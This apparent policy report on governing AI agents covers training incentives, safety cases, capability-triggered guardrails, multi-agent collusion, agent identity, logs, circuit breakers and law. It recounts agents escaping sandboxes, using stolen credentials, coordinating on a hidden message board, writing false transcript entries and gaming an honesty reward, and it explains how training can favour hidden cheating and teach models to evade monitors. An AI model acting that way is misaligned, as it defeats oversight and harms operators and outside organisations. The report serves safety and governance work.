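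Punishing misconduct creates another problem, because training can punish only what a grader detects. Suppose an undetected cheat earns one point and a detected cheat loses one. An agent that cheats openly and is caught 90% of the time averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points. An agent that hides its cheating and is caught 10% of the time averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. Even if an honest report that the task is impossible earned 0.3 points, training would eliminate open cheating but favour hidden cheating over the honest report.

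A developer can reduce this danger by removing opportunities to cheat, which lowers the reward for both kinds. It can also keep some monitors out of training so that models do not learn to avoid them. Ending a run when a monitor raises an alarm may still teach models to avoid that monitor, since an agent whose run ends early also loses its reward. Anthropic says it modified the classifier in its training environments to avoid encouraging models to evade it.

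Mistakes can undermine these precautions. Like OpenAI, Anthropic tries not to train on its models' written reasoning, but it found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally done so. In February, it also found that Mythos Preview was gaming an honesty reward by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments before continuing.

Even without such accidents, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives, as Fortune (2026) points out. OpenAI says it designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to lie in their reasoning. If that training fails, detectors that examine a model's internal activity provide some protection, because they do not depend on what the model writes.

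### Safety cases

Because each of these measures can fail, a developer needs to explain why it believes the combination is enough. It can do this in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

The same method could apply to internal tests. A safety case for ExploitGym might have claimed that the agents could neither reach the internet nor contact one another, and listed the evidence for each claim. The alert on 27 June would have contradicted the second claim. OpenAI would then have had to stop the test until it had a new argument, and the responders would not have had to decide whether the activity was unusual for a hacking test.

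A safety case also needs evidence from tests of the agents as a group, or good evidence that they could not form one. It is not enough to show that each agent behaves well alone, or that the models have no hidden goal that they pursue in every situation. Anderson points out that the absence of such a goal would not have ruled out the July incident, in which many agents misbehaved in response to the same circumstances.

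### Abilities that should trigger guardrails

OpenAI's monitoring rules use model names as thresholds. The rules are therefore easy to apply, but a developer may classify a model after its agents have started behaving dangerously. Agents were already leaving notes for one another in May, three months before OpenAI introduced its current requirements.

Observed abilities would be a useful second trigger. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), the computer engineer Daniel Alabi argues that an agent can acquire new capabilities during a long task. Each change should therefore lead to a new assessment of what the agent can do, which tools it should have and whether it should continue. The table lists proposed triggers that follow this principle, based on the evidence from 2026.

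| Observed ability | Guardrail it should trigger | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Works for many hours on a task without giving up | Monitoring of the whole run, and a review before the agent receives a larger budget | Agents with larger budgets were more likely to use the July message board |
| Finds other agents through shared storage | Separate copies of shared services for each run, and tests of the agents as a group | A new board appeared within about two days of the store's return |
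| Escapes from a sandbox, even in a drill | Offline operation behind at least two independent barriers | OpenAI's agents combined several unknown flaws to get out |
| Uses a login that nobody gave it | Automatic blocking, and a halt to every run on the same task | Stolen credentials reached the board within half an hour |
| Accepts permission from another agent | No collaboration tools until it reliably refuses such permission in group tests | A peer's "GO" overcame an agent's doubts |
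| Recognises tests or conceals its reasoning | Monitors that do not rely on written reasoning, and less weight on good test results | Good behaviour under observation may not continue elsewhere |

One confirmed case should be enough to trigger the guardrail, because agents that communicate can spread one agent's discovery to hundreds of others. Waiting until a behaviour becomes common makes sense when each agent's mistake affects only its own task. The guardrail should also cover other models of similar or greater capability until tests show they lack the ability, since both IM1 and GPT-5.6 Sol agents used the July board.

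Developers should be slower to remove guardrails than to add them. A repaired sandbox that passes a few tests may still have other flaws, as OpenAI's red-teaming showed, so someone outside the team that wants to resume work should check the evidence. Developers could then loosen restrictions for one task without loosening them for every use of the model.

These measures would delay some research, and a developer may not be able to introduce them all at once. Separating runs should come first because it prevents agents from sharing discoveries, even when a monitor does not understand their reasoning, and makes the remaining barriers harder to defeat.

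## Guardrails between agents of different owners

OpenAI responded late in July, but it could halt its own tests, read its agents' reasoning and change their permissions. When agents belong to different companies, nobody has that much control over all of them.

Suppose a school wants 30 printers, and its purchasing agent compares four shops on an online marketplace. Each shop lets an agent set its prices. In early January, all four charge $200 per printer. By early March they all charge $240, although the wholesale price has not changed, so the school would pay $1,200 more. The shops' agents may have agreed on the increase in messages, or each may have learned separately that the others match every price cut.

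| Who | What they could notice | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The school | Higher prices, but not the reason for them | Wait, buy elsewhere or complain |
| Each shop | Its own agent's records and its own rising profit | Tell its agent to charge less, at its own expense |
| The marketplace | All four shops' prices, but not their costs or their agents' reasoning | Suspend the agents or change its rules |
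| A competition authority | Little until somebody complains | Demand records, and act if the shops broke the law |

The shops and the marketplace are best placed to stop the price rise but have the least reason to, because each shop profits from it and a marketplace that charges commission may profit too. If one company owned all the agents, an employee could compare their records and switch them off. When the agents have different owners, no one has all the records or the power to stop every agent. The owners may also disagree about what agents are allowed to do, and it is unclear who is responsible, since each shop can truthfully say that it only told its agent to make a profit.

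### The Australian government's three tiers

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in August 2026, examines what happens as control becomes divided. It sorts systems into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Typical failures | Examples of controls |
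|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation that runs every agent | Errors that spread, and helper agents that keep running after their supervisor stops | Messages in a fixed format, complete logs, and a shutdown that reaches every helper |
| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a marketplace they join | Collusion, deceptive bargaining and unauthorised purchases | Shared identities and logs, joint tests, cooling-off periods and market-wide monitoring |
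| Open environments | Nobody with authority over all the agents | False identities, and agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown | Distrust of strangers, few permissions, spending caps and voluntary identity standards |

The four shops are in the middle tier because they accepted the marketplace's terms. The school's agent would enter an open environment if it searched the whole web for sellers. An organisation can also change tier without noticing. A shop that builds a customer-service agent for human customers may think it controls the whole system, but it loses that control once a customer sends an AI agent to deal with it.

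The institute examines how four practices fail as control becomes divided. One is attribution, which means working out who caused an outcome. Within one company this mostly requires good records, but separate companies each hold only part of the record. Even with a complete record, it might not be possible to identify a culprit for the printer prices, because each agent's decision to match the others was reasonable on its own. The institute concludes that in such cases only the whole set of agents can be called the cause.

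Authorisation keeps agents within the limits their principals set. In one of the institute's examples, a buyer gives its agent a $20,000 limit and reduces it to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If both agents belonged to one company, a manager could reverse the mistake, but here the seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

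The other two practices are oversight and evaluation. Each shop can oversee only its own agent, so it may miss a pattern that involves all four. It also cannot run its own tests on its rivals' agents. It can build and test imitations, but the results will depend on its guesses about how the real agents work.

The institute lets each organisation choose which of its controls to use, and the report states that it does not commit the government to any action. Much of the institute's advice for the upper two tiers is untested, because the companies it consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose. In its examples, agents that negotiate with suppliers and freight carriers still mostly deal with people.

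### Identifying agents and their permissions

An agent's identity should link it to a person or organisation that answers for it. Otherwise, an agent with a bad record can return under a new name, or one agent can pose as many agents, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88. A marketplace that counted agents with the same owner as independent reviewers could easily trust the wrong seller.

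Identification would reveal whether the four shops' agents secretly belonged to one owner, but it would miss collusion between separate owners because colluding agents can all have valid credentials.

Other businesses also need to know what an agent's owner has allowed it to do. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a signed credential that names the owner, the agent and its permissions. The credential expires at a set time, and the owner can cancel it sooner. If the agent passes work to a helper, the helper's permissions should be narrower. For example, a purchasing agent with $7,500 to spend by Friday could give a delivery agent $500 to spend by Thursday. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the central gap in accountability is the lack of a working standard for checking these chains of delegation.

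Shared permissions make the checks harder. Suppose two agents share a $1,000 budget. Each checks the balance, finds $1,000 and spends $800, so together they spend $1,600. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that would reserve the money before issuing a single-use credential, so the second purchase would fail. Shared permissions are also harder to cancel. If two departments have authorised the same delivery agent, one department's withdrawal should not cut off the other. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that keeps the agent's access as long as one independent authorisation remains valid.

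In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether identity and permission systems for agents would work at scale. Payment companies have since put part of the idea into use. In January 2026, Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia, which lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things and lets the merchant and banks involved see that an agent made the purchase. Google has published a payment protocol that ties the user's signed permission to the contents of the transaction, so any later change to the order is detectable.

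These systems can establish that an agent had permission to pay, but not that it bargained well or that the sellers set their prices independently. The agent may even buy something its owner did not want. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* covers an industry conference where the technology chief of the identity company iProov raised the problem of agents that pass authentication although nobody has verified the specific intention behind their actions.

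The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on broader guidance and in October 2026 published ten principles in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they include giving each agent its own identity, limiting it to minimal and temporary access, and keeping a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, and it has not yet run its planned demonstrations.

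*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that model developers vouch for the model, agent developers build the credential system, and the organisations that use agents manage the credentials. Cancelling a credential may be the hardest part, because without a central provider there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might accept it. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem but work poorly for long-running agents.

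### Records that outsiders can check

A tamper-evident log is a record that reveals later changes to it. *Right to History* (2026) reviewed several systems for building and controlling agents and found that none produced a lasting record of this kind that outsiders could verify. If each of the four shops kept one, an investigator could put the entries in order and look for messages sent before the price rises.

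Signing a log entry shows who vouches for it but does not make it true. In July, OpenAI's agents wrote false entries in their own transcripts, and signing those entries would only have preserved them. The logs would also contain the shops' pricing plans, which would make collusion easier if competitors could read them, so a neutral party should hold the logs.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further and proposes a legal identity for agents, the "A-corp". Investigators could trace each signed action through the chain of permissions to a human principal. This would help if an agent made an unauthorised purchase, but less in the printer case, where investigators would find four principals, each responsible for one apparently reasonable decision.

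### Delays and circuit breakers

Slowing agents down works well against runaway feedback. The textbook price in the earlier example took about sixty rounds to reach millions of dollars. That takes an hour if the price changes every minute, but two months if it changes once a day, which is long enough that somebody will probably notice.

Delays are much less effective against collusion. Anthropic's agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round of their pricing game, so even at one round a day they would have needed only three days. A cooling-off period would let the school cancel a purchase its agent made by mistake, but it wouldn't help the school find a cheaper printer if every shop charged $240.

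Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically when prices move too far. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes similar measures for markets in which agents trade. The system might first limit how often agents can act, and stop them only if the problem continues. For breakers that protect a shared resource, the paper advises keeping the trigger thresholds secret so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them.

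Choosing the trigger is difficult. The price of the printers rose 20% in about nine weeks, or roughly 2% a week, so a breaker set at 10% a week would never have tripped. A more sensitive breaker would also trip on price rises that didn't involve collusion. If the wholesale price had risen by $40, four competing shops might well have raised their prices together. The institute's own example is too optimistic because it assumes that monitoring price patterns will reveal colluding sellers. The marketplace would also need information about costs, and ideally a forced price cut like the one in the Q-learning experiments.

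The marketplace must then decide what to stop. Freezing prices would keep them high, while suspending all four agents might leave the school with nobody to buy from. Requiring people to set prices while the marketplace investigates would be better. If the agents traded on several marketplaces, no single operator could stop them everywhere. Operators have no established way to coordinate a halt, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator whose halt caused losses.

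### Tests in simulated markets

A marketplace could also require pricing agents to pass a test in a simulated market before they set real prices. The testers would bring together agents from several suppliers and try the same forced price cut on them.

An agent that would later collude could pass a short test with unfamiliar partners. The Q-learning programs, for example, colluded much less with new partners at first but soon relearned to collude. The test should therefore last long enough for agents to adapt, and the marketplace should repeat it after release.

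In a 2025 essay, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out that no framework required or even enabled AI developers to test how their agents interact. It proposed neutral test environments, coordinated by bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, and common norms of behaviour for agents. By August 2026, several projects were developing shared test environments, but the Gradient Institute still listed the lack of them as an open problem.

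In the available tests, such as the Colosseum experiments and those on Microsoft's platform, researchers controlled every agent. These tests show that researchers can study groups of agents and sometimes disrupt collusion, but competing companies would have to agree to hand over their agents before researchers could test them the same way.

### Reporting incidents

In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents undermine their operators' controls during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices include stopping the unwanted behaviour, confirming that the agents are contained before work resumes, and notifying the government.

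Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices neglect outsiders harmed by agents. Parnes has a commercial interest in the subject as the co-founder of a security company, but the objection is sound. A developer can inform the government and still leave an affected company unaware that it should replace its passwords. A duty to notify victims would not have warned Hugging Face earlier, because it discovered the July attack before OpenAI did. Such a duty could matter more for the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI had informed of its agents' unauthorised activity by late October.

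The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But the printer prices would probably not count as an incident under either law, since no developer lost control of a model and nobody was hurt. A marketplace could fill this gap by requiring sellers to report signs of collusion. It would still need its own monitoring, because sellers that profit from collusion have little reason to report it.

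### What the law covers

By December 2026, few rules dealt directly with interactions between agents. The table lists the main ones in the United States and the EU, along with an international standard.

| Rule | Status | Does it cover interactions? |
|---|---|---|
| US and EU competition law | In force | Yes, if firms agree or coordinate to restrict competition |
| California's AB 325 on pricing algorithms | In force since January 2026 | Partly, if two or more firms use a common algorithm |
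| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Only indirectly, through each provider's duties for its own model |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only indirectly, through each developer's duties |
| ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI | Voluntary standard | Mainly covers management within one organisation |
| NIST's identity principles | Guidance | Partly, through identity and permissions |
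| US incident practices | Voluntary | Partly, when agents in training or tests break controls |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models mentions collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that providers should consider. But each provider assesses its own model, so nobody has to test the combination of models that customers will create.

Competition law still applies when software sets the prices. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. If the four shops agreed to use one pricing program to keep prices high, they would probably break both laws. If their agents fixed a minimum price in messages that no employee read, it would be less clear whether the shops themselves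 had made an agreement. If each agent separately learned to match the others, there might be no agreement, even though the school paid the same $240.

California's AB 325 bars firms from using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes such cases easier to bring, because a complaint does not have to rule out that the firms acted independently. The law could apply if the four shops bought their agents from one supplier that used competitors' data. It probably would not apply if the owners had developed their agents separately, without conspiracy or coercion.

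A marketplace can go further than the law against collusion by forbidding agents that punish price cuts and testing agents for this behaviour. The rule applies to what agents do, so nobody has to prove what their owners intended. Banning matching prices would not solve the problem, because competition also pushes prices together.

Other areas of law also predate AI agents. A payments lawyer quoted in Biometric Update says that credit card regulations currently provide the protection against fraudulent purchases by agents. The law on delegation could also help, but legislators and courts developed it for human representatives such as estate agents.

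### Privacy and the power of large firms

Critics can object that identifying every agent would let companies track the people who use them. A person whose agent compared medicines, looked for a divorce lawyer and booked a hotel might leave one linked record of all three. Central monitoring could also show a marketplace its sellers' business plans, which it could exploit if it sold competing products. Small firms might struggle with the cost of compliance, while large technology companies might end up deciding whose agents could trade.

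Supporters of identification reply that a credential need not reveal everything about its owner. A buyer's agent could prove that it has enough money without disclosing its bank balance. It could also use a different identifier with each shop, and a neutral body could link the identifiers in an investigation. This protects the buyer's privacy from shops but not from the neutral body, so the law would need to limit when that body may link the records.

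Companies can also share warnings without sharing all their data. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their detection of fraud by exchanging patterns instead of customer records, although the Australian report gives no figure for the improvement. Sellers are less likely than banks to cooperate voluntarily, because they profit from collusion, while banks lose money to fraud.

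Keeping identification cheap and open answers the objection about large firms. Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates for secure websites, shows that this can work, but agents have no equivalent. The standards behind such a service would also have to work across suppliers. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less duplication between two of the main internet standards bodies than one might expect. However, many other organisations are working on separate parts of the problem, and the Gradient Institute warns that incompatible systems could still tie customers to one supplier.

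The objection is strongest against identifying every agent for every purpose. An agent that only reads public prices can do little harm, so a shop rarely needs to know whose it is. But the owner should be identifiable when an agent spends money, signs contracts or sets prices for thousands of customers, because it can then do much more harm. Biometric Update reports that NIST likewise intends organisations to apply its principles according to risk.
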